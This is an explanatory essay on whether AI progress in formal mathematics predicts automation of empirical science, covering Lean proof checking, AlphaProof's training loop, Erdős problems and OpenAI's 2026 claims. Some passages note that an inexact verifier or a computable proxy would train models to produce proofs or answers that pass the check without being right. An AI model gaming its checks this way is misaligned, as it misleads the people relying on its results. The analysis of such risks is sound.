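# Whether AI results in formal mathematics predict automation of empirical science

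## What is being inferred from mathematics to empirical science?

Since 2024, AI systems have gone from olympiad problems to claimed solutions of research problems that had been open for decades, often with computer-checked proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten such results. Some people treat this record as a forecast about the rest of science. In its simplest form, their argument is that AI now proves hard theorems, so it will soon do the work of experimental scientists. The version in the everyday press is milder, as in Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), which said the new skill could speed up discoveries in medicine, engineering and other fields that depend on mathematics.

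The roboticist and AI researcher King (2026) points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that mathematicians settle their claims by proof and experimenters settle theirs by physical experiment. An empirical claim is a claim about the world whose acceptance depends on observation or experiment and not on deduction alone, such as the claim that a drug lowers blood pressure or that a certain yeast gene codes for a certain enzyme. Whether AI systems' success with theorems predicts success with empirical claims depends on why they succeed with theorems, and people who draw the inference give several reasons.

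### What a computer checks when it checks a proof

A formal proof is a proof in a computer language that lets a program check every step mechanically. Most recent AI work in mathematics uses Lean, a proof assistant, which is such a language together with its checking program. Here is a small theorem in Lean:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The top line names the theorem and states that a + b equals b + a for any two natural numbers a and b. The bottom line is the proof, which applies a fact already in Lean's library, that the order of addition makes no difference, to a and b. Lean's kernel, the small trusted part of the program, checks whether the proof establishes the statement, and accepts the theorem because it does. Someone who typed `Nat.mul_comm`, the corresponding fact about multiplication, instead would get an error.

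Lean's developers keep the kernel small so that people can audit it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) explains that a proof that passes and uses no unproved assumptions can then be wrong only if the checker is wrong. Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, which is useful when the writer is a language model. The guarantee covers only the formal statement. If someone had meant to state the theorem above for multiplication but typed plus signs by mistake, Lean would still accept the two lines.

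Most mathematics exists only as ordinary prose and formulas. Autoformalization is machine translation of that text into a formal language such as Lean. For example, it would turn "the order in which you add two numbers doesn't matter" into the top line above, and a textbook argument into the bottom one. Doing this by hand is slow. Formalizing the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took more than a decade. A system called Gauss, from the company Math, Inc., recently turned a paper on sphere packing in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of Lean, and the company told Scientific American that it gave the system only the paper. The kernel checks the proof, but it is hard to judge whether the translated statement is the right one. *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026), a survey of the field, makes this point. Researchers have also begun to propose autoformalization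 outside mathematics. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) includes legal reasoning and scientific discovery among the possible uses.

Developers can also use a proof checker to train a model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and a verifier checks each one. A verifier is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate answer, such as Lean's kernel or a set of tests for a computer program. If 3 of 64 attempted proofs pass, training adjusts the model to make attempts like those 3 more likely. The cycle then repeats on new problems, without a person grading the attempts. School problems with numerical answers don't require Lean, because a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one. A research-level proof has no final number to compare, and Ju and Dong see proof assistants as a solution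 because training can use their feedback on each logical step as a reward.

### What automating an empirical science would take

An experimental scientist chooses a question, forms a hypothesis, designs an experiment that could distinguish it from rival hypotheses, runs the experiment and interprets the data. If all goes well, the result is a correct claim. Automating an empirical science means building systems that can do every step without a person.

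Many systems with "scientist" in their description fall short of that demanding standard. King distinguishes several kinds of system. An AI scientific assistant helps with a task, such as a literature search, under close human direction. An agentic system plans and carries out computational research but need not involve physical experiments. In an autonomous laboratory (King's term is "self-driving laboratory"), software chooses experiments and robots carry them out within a defined domain. He reserves the name AI Scientist for a system that integrates the whole cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised theory.

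King's own robot Adam, built in the 2000s to study yeast genetics, is a useful case for setting the standard for automated science. Adam represented rival hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to decide between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robots, interpreted the data and revised the probability of each hypothesis. It produced knowledge that no human had supplied. But as Gusev and Bernal Neira note, people had engineered its model of the organism, its assays, its search space and its hardware in advance. Adam automated the middle of the process in one area of biology, while people still chose the question and the terms in which to ask it.

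The last requirement, that the claim be right, can also fail when the earlier steps are carried out without mistakes. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a community roadmap, distinguishes verification, which checks whether the workflow ran correctly, from validation, which checks whether the result corresponds to physical reality. If someone mislabelled the cell line, the claim can be false even though the robot pipetted flawlessly and the software calculated the correct p-value. A theorem, by contrast, needs no validation beyond a correct run of the checker, once its formal statement is the intended one.

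### Szegedy's argument and a laboratory's version of it

Szegedy (2020) made an early and unusually explicit version of the optimistic case. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, written at Google Research, he argued that autoformalization could lead machines to general-purpose reasoning across all of mathematics and computer science. He had gone further in a July 2019 draft, predicting that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning within a decade and that the best chance of getting there was to build a superhuman mathematician first.

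The draft defines mathematics broadly, as anything that people can specify precisely. Reasoning about a chip design or the consequences of a physical model therefore counts as mathematical once its premises are formal. A proof assistant can check such reasoning, and because its kernel stays small and unchanged, the learning system around it can become arbitrarily complicated without endangering correctness. But the system has little to learn from, because people have formalized only a tiny part of mathematics, and nobody knows how to define an "interesting" theorem well enough for a machine to explore usefully on its own. Autoformalization would supply more material by translating the written literature into formal mathematics. Szegedy expected the translator and the prover to improve each other, since a stronger prover fills larger holes in informal arguments and better translation gives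 the prover more to learn from. He thought a system that could learn practically any area of mathematics this way would probably also cope with all scientific disciplines "once they are formalized precisely".

That closing condition is the weak point for experimental science. Mathematicians already agree on the definitions needed to formalize number theory, but formalizing cell biology would require deciding which variables matter and which assumptions hold, and those decisions are a good part of biologists' work. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026), an attempt to bring machine checking to other sciences, encounters this difficulty even in ordinary claims such as "the treatment effect is not significant". Such a claim has no canonical mathematical model, since units, probability distributions and sampling assumptions can all vary. Szegedy recognized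 a related but smaller problem with mathematical texts. He wrote that his plan could fail if the translator mastered one domain but never generalized to the next.

The mathematical half of his forecast looks good in 2026, though progress has come by a partly different route. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a nearly 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly distance 1 apart. The model was a general-purpose reasoner with no special training for mathematics, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI argued that the abilities to keep a complicated argument coherent, connect distant areas of knowledge and produce work that survives expert scrutiny are also useful in biology, physics, materials science, engineering and medicine, and described them as part of its longer-term path toward "more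 automated research". In the same announcement, OpenAI left it to people to choose the problems and interpret the results. Taken literally, it is promising very strong assistants, which is well short of an experimental science that runs without scientists.

### Four versions of the inference

Someone who predicts the automation of empirical science from AI results in formal mathematics may be making one or more of four claims. People often make these claims together (Szegedy's argument contains at least three), but evidence for one may have no bearing on another.

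(a) *Mathematics leads and science follows after a lag.* Gusev and Bernal Neira, for instance, expect agents to move far ahead of people in some fields, "probably in mathematics first". If (a) is right, empirical fields should pass through roughly the same stages as mathematics, from examination problems to small new results to long-open questions, and the lag should be regular enough that an observer could estimate it from the early stages and correctly predict the later ones. Evidence against (a) would include a lag that keeps growing or differs wildly between fields, or laboratory successes that arrive independently of progress in mathematics. Adam's discoveries already count somewhat against it, since they date from 2009, long before language models could prove anything difficult, though a defender can fairly answer that Adam was a narrow machine and (a) concerns general ones. The more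 serious weakness is that (a) includes no causal link between progress in mathematics and progress in science. Without one, we can infer little from mathematics coming first about how long science will take to follow, or whether it will follow at all. The other three versions each propose a link.

(b) *One general reasoning ability drives both.* OpenAI's statement is mostly of this kind. Ju and Dong hypothesize that training on a very wide range of tasks forces a model to compress them into shared internal representations, and that part of what the tasks share may be general-purpose reasoning. If so, a model that improves at mathematics should also improve at chemistry and experimental design without extra training in either, and the best models in mathematics should tend to be the best in science. (b) would be less plausible if training on mathematics raised mathematics scores and little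 else. It could also fail in a subtler way, if the gains carried over to written science questions but not to decisions about what to do next in the lab.

(c) *Mathematical skill is an input to science.* On this view, a model's mathematical skill doesn't have to transfer to other subjects, because a chemist can use a theorem prover that can't do chemistry. The start-up Axiom, which is building an AI mathematician, bases its case on the claim that every complex system people want to understand, including protein folding, "ultimately reduces to mathematical structures". Harmonic, a competitor, expects mathematical superintelligence to "greatly accelerate" human progress in science and engineering.

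How much acceleration (c) allows depends on how much of the work is mathematics. If mathematics takes up a share *p* of a project's time, and everything else stays the same, then instant mathematics can speed the project up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *p*). For a hypothetical theoretical project with *p* at 80%, that is a factor of five. For a hypothetical project that spends 10% of its time on mathematics and the rest waiting for cell cultures, it is about 1.1. So (c) predicts large gains in theory-heavy fields and small ones where measurement takes most of the time. It would count against (c) if mathematics came to take almost no time and even the theory-heavy fields moved no faster. Axiom's point about reduction does not remove the limit. Even if protein folding obeys equations, equations may not be what biologists lack. Patient recruitment, which *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific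 Discovery* (2026) discusses, is one bottleneck in clinical trials, and proving theorems does not relieve it. Even at its strongest, (c) is a claim about speed, and it is compatible with people doing every experimental step.

(d) *The training recipe works wherever someone can build a verifier.* On this view, AI succeeded in mathematics because of the checker and the rewards it makes possible. Axiom holds this view too. It describes Lean as a source of perfect ground truth and scalable rewards, but expects model judges to fail on truly novel proofs. TWIML AI's podcast page *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* presents Szegedy's more recent position in similar terms, saying that verifiable data can be used to train models that surpass human scientists in specialized domains. The recipe already has some applications beyond theorems. *Formal Mathematical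 Reasoning* (2024), a position paper, counted verifiable generation of code and hardware designs among its emerging applications.

If (d) is right, AI should advance through the sciences in order of how easily and reliably their results can be verified, regardless of how hard people find them. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) describes this kind of gradient. Anyone can run a candidate program, pass a formal theorem to a kernel, or rerun a numerical calculation, but it takes an expert to judge whether a physical approximation holds in a given regime or whether a result explains anything. The record so far is consistent with (d). According to *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, the strongest claims of autonomous discovery have come from mathematics and computation, where a machine can check the result. This is weak support, though, because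 we would expect the same if (a) were right. A field with a fast and reliable verifier where this kind of training made no progress would be stronger evidence, but against (d).

The inference depends largely on whether developers can build an automatic checker for scientific claims. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* credits automatic checking in Lean with removing a critical bottleneck in mathematics, and says that similar acceleration elsewhere depends on dealing with the validation bottlenecks of each science. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) argues that science has no procedure that decides whether a hypothesis is true, so automated research will have to rely on partial checks. In practice, a developer may fall back on a proxy that a computer can calculate, such as prediction error on held-out data. The recipe will then produce models that score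 well on the proxy, but their scores won't establish how often they are right about the world. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that the capability of Adam and its relatives has already carried over to later language-model agents, but that most of these agents lack the checking that was built into the earlier systems.

Versions (b) and (d) differ most in their predictions for a field like ecology, where one experiment can take years and no program can score the conclusion. If AI succeeded in mathematics because of general reasoning, a model that proves hard theorems should already be a capable ecologist, at least in theory. If it succeeded because of the verifier, ecology should be among the last fields to change.

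## What have AI systems done in mathematics?

In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with help from a second system for geometry. A year later OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores. An OpenAI researcher, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, pointed out that laboratories were still testing new models on grade-school problems in 2024, and that by the time of the gold medal their models had become too good for those problems, and two harder sets of school mathematics questions, to be useful tests. Olympiad problems have known answers, and their setters expect a gifted teenager to solve one in an hour or two, so the inference to empirical science depends more on the companies' later work on unsolved problems.

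Some open questions suit a computer unusually well because a program can score any candidate answer. Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve for these questions. A language model edits a program that produces a candidate, an automatic evaluator scores the result, and the model starts the next round of edits from the better programs. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes this as the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. Terence Tao and three co-authors also tried the system on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known answer in most of them and beat it in several.

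Progress has also been fast on the degree–diameter problem, which is to find the largest network in which no node has more than *d* links and no two nodes are more than *k* steps apart. A community table lists the record for 126 combinations of *d* and *k*. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports that the table gained 192 new records between January and 7 October 2026, across 80 of those combinations. He warns that the older history is incomplete and that the table can't establish that AI caused the burst.

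### The Erdős problems

Many of the best-known results concern problems listed on one website. Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions across more than 1,000 papers, and in 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them online and marking each one open or solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how AI companies came to use the list as a benchmark.

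The first big claim was a mistake. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom, who runs the site listing the problems, replied that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding published papers that he had missed.

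Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, made the same mistake at Christmas, when he announced an AI solution to Problem 333 and another user pointed out within hours that Erdős had settled it in 1977. By 4 January 2026, Barreto and his friend Liam Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. Nobody could find an earlier proof, and Barreto used Harmonic's prover Aristotle to certify the logic.

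Google DeepMind's two runs on Bloom's list are more informative than any single success, because the company reported how many problems it tried. In January 2026 a team went through 700 conjectures marked open and found four new solutions and nine old, forgotten ones. In May a second team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 problems (2.5%), at a few hundred dollars per problem. These 353 were a subset that people had already written in formal logic.

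The unit-distance result, which OpenAI announced on 20 May, is much more significant than most of these. If *n* points lie on a suitably scaled square grid, about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs of them are exactly distance 1 apart, for some constant *c*. The exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount. OpenAI's model disproved this by finding an infinite family of arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) such pairs, for some fixed *δ* greater than 0. The construction uses algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to this question. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and one of nine mathematicians who commented in a companion paper, wrote that he would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

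People improved the bound within weeks, and four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, on sums and products of real numbers.

Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new and had "just executed like an amazing mathematician". In the same article, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard suggests that people made little progress because they believed the conjecture. If she is right, part of the model's advantage was that it looked where experts had stopped looking. That advantage may disappear as experts learn to distrust old conjectures.

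Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI put the cost of its ten August results at under $2,000 per problem but did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. The proofs came with Lean formalizations, which OpenAI's staff helped to prepare, so there is less doubt about their correctness than about their novelty. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade.

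Problems chosen by outsiders remove some of this doubt. First Proof, which began in February 2026, consisted of ten research-level problems from experts who had already solved them, at least a couple after the problem had been open for years. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten, so the company could not leave out those that were hard for its model. But the paper also says that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review, so the number solved depends on specialists' judgment.

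### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density they read

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f,  ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an outside force. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million, asks whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. The official formulation allows four answers. Statements A and B say that the flow stays smooth, and C and D say that it can break down, with a smooth outside force permitted.

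On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. In its solution, a smooth force pushes a fluid that starts at rest, forming a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up without limit in finite time, while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

OpenAI launched the effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that others had solved Millennium problems. Groups of agents, all running on an unreleased model, worked on different versions of each problem. Nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours first settled a related question about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations with ν set to zero and, in this case, no outside force. OpenAI's staff then decided to move agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and shared the most useful ideas between groups. They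 also switched to a newer version of the model during the effort. A group of about 10,000 concurrent agents reached the proof 88 hours after the first launch, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise it in Lean. Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

The agents also had an existing method to follow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a singular flow by stacking infinitely many well-behaved ones in a cascade. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the force they needed was too rough to meet the prize conditions. The remaining step was to make the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description, was thrilled by the solution and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

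Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had announced AI-assisted results on related problems 12 hours earlier, suspect that OpenAI benefited from work they did using its models. OpenAI says that it saw none of that work before its release but can't rule out that de-identified usage data helped improve its models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the Lean proof passed, but that a Cambridge team later found that it doesn't match the written proof.

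This theorem is about equations that treat a fluid as infinitely divisible, though someone forecasting empirical science could easily mistake it for a result in physics. Real fluids consist of molecules, and Quanta Magazine points out that the result has no immediate practical consequences. The proof didn't rely on measurements, and no measurement of water could disprove the theorem.

### The October release

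On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, again from an unreleased model, and grouped related papers into 372 "result families". According to DeBardeleben, it had posed about 4,000 open problems to the model. An average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to approximate the answers to computing problems. Another claim is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis would lower that limit to 1/2.

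Reports disagree on the totals. Mint counts 719 papers, which is consistent with 722 minus the three that OpenAI withdrew a day later. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports manuscripts with over 700 pages. This must be a mistake for over 700 manuscripts, since the Navier–Stokes paper alone ran to 166 pages. The number of families is 372, though several outlets give this as the number of problems solved. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* notes that some of the solutions are only partial.

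Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%. Dividing 722 by 4,000 gives 18%, but that counts some results several times. The runs discussed so far compare as follows.

| Run | Problems tried | Reported results | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4 new solutions, 9 old ones found | 0.6% new |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 solutions | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | no figure given | 10 results | unknown |
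| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372 result families | about 9% |

The problems and the rules for counting a success differed from run to run, so the last column doesn't reliably show growth. OpenAI's 9% could be higher or lower than the model's true solve rate. IBTimes Australia says the company published the results it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved other problems. But some of the published results are partial, and some will turn out to be wrong.

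The 9% also depends on how the problems were chosen. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspect that the model poses problems itself, because some were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model may have favoured questions it could answer, and the 9% would be weak evidence of how it does on the problems people most want solved. Andrew Sutherland of MIT has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems on which the model failed, which would help more than any further success.

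OpenAI withdrew three of the collection's 722 papers because of one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two borrowed. It revised 14 more in the same round, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. The share withdrawn doesn't measure how much of the collection is wrong, because few of the papers can have had a careful reader by then. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in number theory, his own field, and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

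According to the repository, about 42% of the main results across the whole collection have a Lean formalization. In October a company representative said that about half of the results were released without full verification. The two figures may count different things, but by either figure, roughly half or more of the results lacked a machine check. If "main results" means one per family, 42% is about 156 families, or 4% of the problems posed. That 4% is a more cautious estimate of what the model has demonstrably done than 9%. Sutherland expects most of the remaining results to be correct or fixable, with some errors that may be serious.

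### The claims of 26 October

Three weeks later OpenAI announced three further results, each more ambitious than nearly anything in the October collection. By late November they were at quite different stages of checking.

The first is a proposed proof, in every dimension, of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves spread out. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*, the proof would also settle the Kakeya conjecture. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length 1 pointing in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but the conjecture says that in *n*-dimensional space it must still have dimension *n*. Mathematicians had already proved this for up to three dimensions. OpenAI formed an expert group for the other two results but not for this one, whose manuscript it put online for anyone to examine. Experts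 were only beginning to work through it in early November, so it is still best treated as a claim.

The second is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The standard test case is 3-SAT, the task of deciding whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. Trying every choice takes 2^*n* steps. Under the hypothesis, any algorithm needs at least *c*^*n* steps in the worst cases, for some fixed *c* greater than 1. OpenAI's model produced an algorithm that, if the proof is right, takes fewer than *c*^*n* steps for every such *c* once *n* is large enough. The algorithm isn't fast enough to settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP.

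Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the Lean proof confirms a slightly weaker bound than the paper's, but one still strong enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Anthropic has also announced a disproof. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who formulated the hypothesis, are organizing an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who has long doubted the hypothesis. That review was still pending on 7 November 2026, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*. The disproof has a good chance of holding up, given the Lean proof and the second company's claim.

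The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use to describe the forces inside the atomic nucleus. The Millennium problem has two parts. The first is to construct the quantum version of the theory rigorously, and the second is to show that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claimed the first part, along with related results on quantum chromodynamics and a "unified completion" of the Standard Model of particle physics. It gave the 1,147-page argument to five physicists, who on 10 November declared themselves satisfied with the pure Yang–Mills result. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they had compared the formal statements with the problem and said they did not claim to fully understand the written proof.

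Two weeks later, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) gave a fuller account in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the object was Yang–Mills theory, so they wrote stronger tests, which it passed. They also found that the submission did not properly credit earlier work, and they released the remaining material without assessing it.

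Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that this is the kind of "weak existence" result that the official problem statement excludes unless someone establishes further properties of the theory. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, written after the full release, he adds that the supposed completion of the Standard Model has no Higgs field and so has nothing to do with that model. His tone is harsh, but his first objection concerns the wording of the prize, and the committee's tests don't answer it. For now, the most defensible reading is that a model produced a valid and probably important theorem about Yang–Mills theory, but that it is disputed whether the theorem amounts to half of a Millennium problem.

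### What kind of problem fell?

The problems AI systems have solved are not a random sample of mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine, the Erdős list suits them because most of its problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do best, and because the problems range from minor to very hard, so some are within reach of an uneven technology. Bloom had also done a good deal to prepare the list by settling on a sensible version of each question that Erdős had left vague. In a conversation that OpenAI hosted in March 2026, Tao and the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, described a similar niche for AI, the many less-studied problems whose solutions can be checked reliably.

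Gowers also observed, in a post of 12 August, that nearly all the most celebrated results had been counterexamples. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* describes the post in detail. A single object is enough to refute a general claim, whereas a proof must cover every case. The unit-distance and Jacobian conjecture results are both refutations of this sort. Gowers counts two of OpenAI's ten August results as well, with reservations. One is the first known group that isn't sofic (roughly, one that arrangements of finitely many objects can't approximate). The other shows that a certain Ramsey number, the size at which a network can no longer avoid a given pattern, grows faster than exponentially.

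He lists eight ways in which mathematicians look for examples, and four of them depend mainly on broad knowledge and huge numbers of attempts. He thinks the models lack a "nose", the sense of when an approach is making progress and when to drop it. Part of his evidence is anecdotal. When he works with GPT-5.6 Pro on an open problem, it often reports that it has reduced the question to a narrower one, and it may do so five times without getting any closer to a solution.

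He offers two explanations. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so models have little material from which to learn when to give up, and a system fast enough to try everything gains little from learning it. This matters when applying these results to experimental science, where each attempt can take weeks and a scientist who couldn't tell when to give up would run out of money.

Gowers wrote that models can prove difficult statements as well as find counterexamples, but that their best proofs don't yet match their best disproofs. The contrast is also less sharp than it sounds. A singular flow is a single object, and so is a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, but after finding one, somebody must still prove that the flow blows up while the force stays smooth, or that the algorithm is fast on every possible input. Those are hard universal statements.

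Some of the autumn claims don't fit the pattern. The claimed results on local smoothing in every dimension and on the zeros of the zeta function are both theorems about all cases. If both hold up, the gap that Gowers saw in August will have narrowed a great deal within three months. They are the best evidence against his pattern, but they are also among the least checked, since the reports of October and early November don't describe either as confirmed.

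A more persistent complaint is that the AI results lack new concepts. Mathematicians told Mint that they had found no surprising ideas or new lines of inquiry in OpenAI's hundreds of papers, and Martínez-Zoroa called the Navier–Stokes paper "a bit of a Frankenstein" of different parts of research. The Yang–Mills proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s, which was very complicated but had no obvious obstacle. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official Yang–Mills problem, believes that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. He sees no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is pretty far off. On this view, the models supply an enormous amount of expert labour for approaches that people have already begun. That would still transform any science held back mainly by a shortage of such labour.

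The complaint may be premature. New concepts are hard to recognize in papers that few people have digested, and bad writing can hide a good idea. The strongest evidence against the complaint is the unit-distance construction, which used tools from a distant field. Mathematicians quickly found another use for related tools. Michael Douglas, a member of the Yang–Mills committee, called the day of the October release the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. Gowers has said he will change his mind when a model produces a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, and he expects that to happen. The problem asks how many points one can choose from a grid with three positions in each of *n* dimensions without any three lying in a line. The 2016 bound was far better than the old ones, and the method was unlike anything Gowers had considered trying.

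## How does proof checking train a prover, and what does it leave unchecked?

If exact checking explains why AI became good at mathematics, AlphaProof should be the best example. Google DeepMind trained the system using Lean's proof checks as feedback before it reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes the method.

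### AlphaProof's training loop

AlphaProof's main component is a neural network with about 3 billion parameters. It takes the state of an unfinished Lean proof, meaning the facts available so far and the goals still to prove. It outputs possible next steps, which Lean users call tactics, and an estimate of how many more the proof will need. DeepMind first trained the network on code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people wrote for Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics in Lean.

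After this, the network could write legal Lean, but it had few problems to train on. DeepMind made more by autoformalization, using a language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary text into about 80 million formal statements, often with many versions of the same problem. Mistranslations do little harm at this stage. If the translator drops a condition, the network trains on a different problem from the one in the textbook, but the kernel still checks proofs of that problem correctly. Some of the altered statements are false, so AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them.

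The training then runs in a loop.

1. The system takes a formal statement and tries to prove either it or its negation.
2. The network proposes next steps. Lean carries out each one and returns the new state of the proof or an error. A tree search, similar to the one in DeepMind's chess and Go programs, puts more effort into the branches that look most promising. If a step splits the goal into several cases, the search has to finish all of them.
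3. When no goals remain, Lean checks the complete proof.
4. Training makes the steps of successful proofs more likely in similar positions, and corrects the network's estimates of how far those positions were from the end.
5. The improved network goes back to the first step, where it can now prove some statements that were too hard for the earlier version.

This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, or as much computing as 4,000 of Google's AI chips do in 20 days.

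The loop can't make progress on a problem that is far too hard, because AlphaProof never finds a successful proof to learn from. DeepMind therefore gives the system extra training focused on that problem after it has seen it, a method DeepMind calls test-time reinforcement learning. A language model generates up to millions of variants of the problem, and AlphaProof runs the same loop on those. If the problem concerns all whole numbers, for example, one variant might cover only the even ones. Learning to prove the easier variants helps the network prove harder ones, and sometimes the original.

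People translated the 2024 olympiad problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, including one that only five contestants solved. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The four full solutions, at seven points each, earned 28 of 42 points, one short of gold. The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of its three solutions.

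### Why an exact verdict is so useful

In its simplest form, the reward for an attempted proof *y* of a statement *x* is

r(*x*, *y*) = 1 if the kernel accepts *y* as a proof of *x*, and 0 otherwise.

AlphaProof's version of the reward also subtracts a point for every step, so shorter proofs score better. If a model makes many attempts at *x*, its average reward estimates *p*, its chance of proving *x* on one attempt, and training is meant to increase *p*.

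The chance *p* that a single attempt solves a hard problem may be tiny, but the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one proof, and 50,000 attempts give more than 99%. No mathematician would read 50,000 attempts of which about five are right. A computer can check them in parallel at little cost, and checking the same proof again gives the same result.

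A checker's exactness matters as much as the cost of running it. If a checker wrongly accepted 1% of bad proofs, it would pass about 500 bad ones along with the five good ones, and training would mostly teach the model to write bad proofs that the checker accepts.

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) generalized this in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it, and he gave five conditions that make a task easy to verify:

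- People agree on what counts as a good solution.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A developer can check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the solution's real quality.
- It is easy to rank solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

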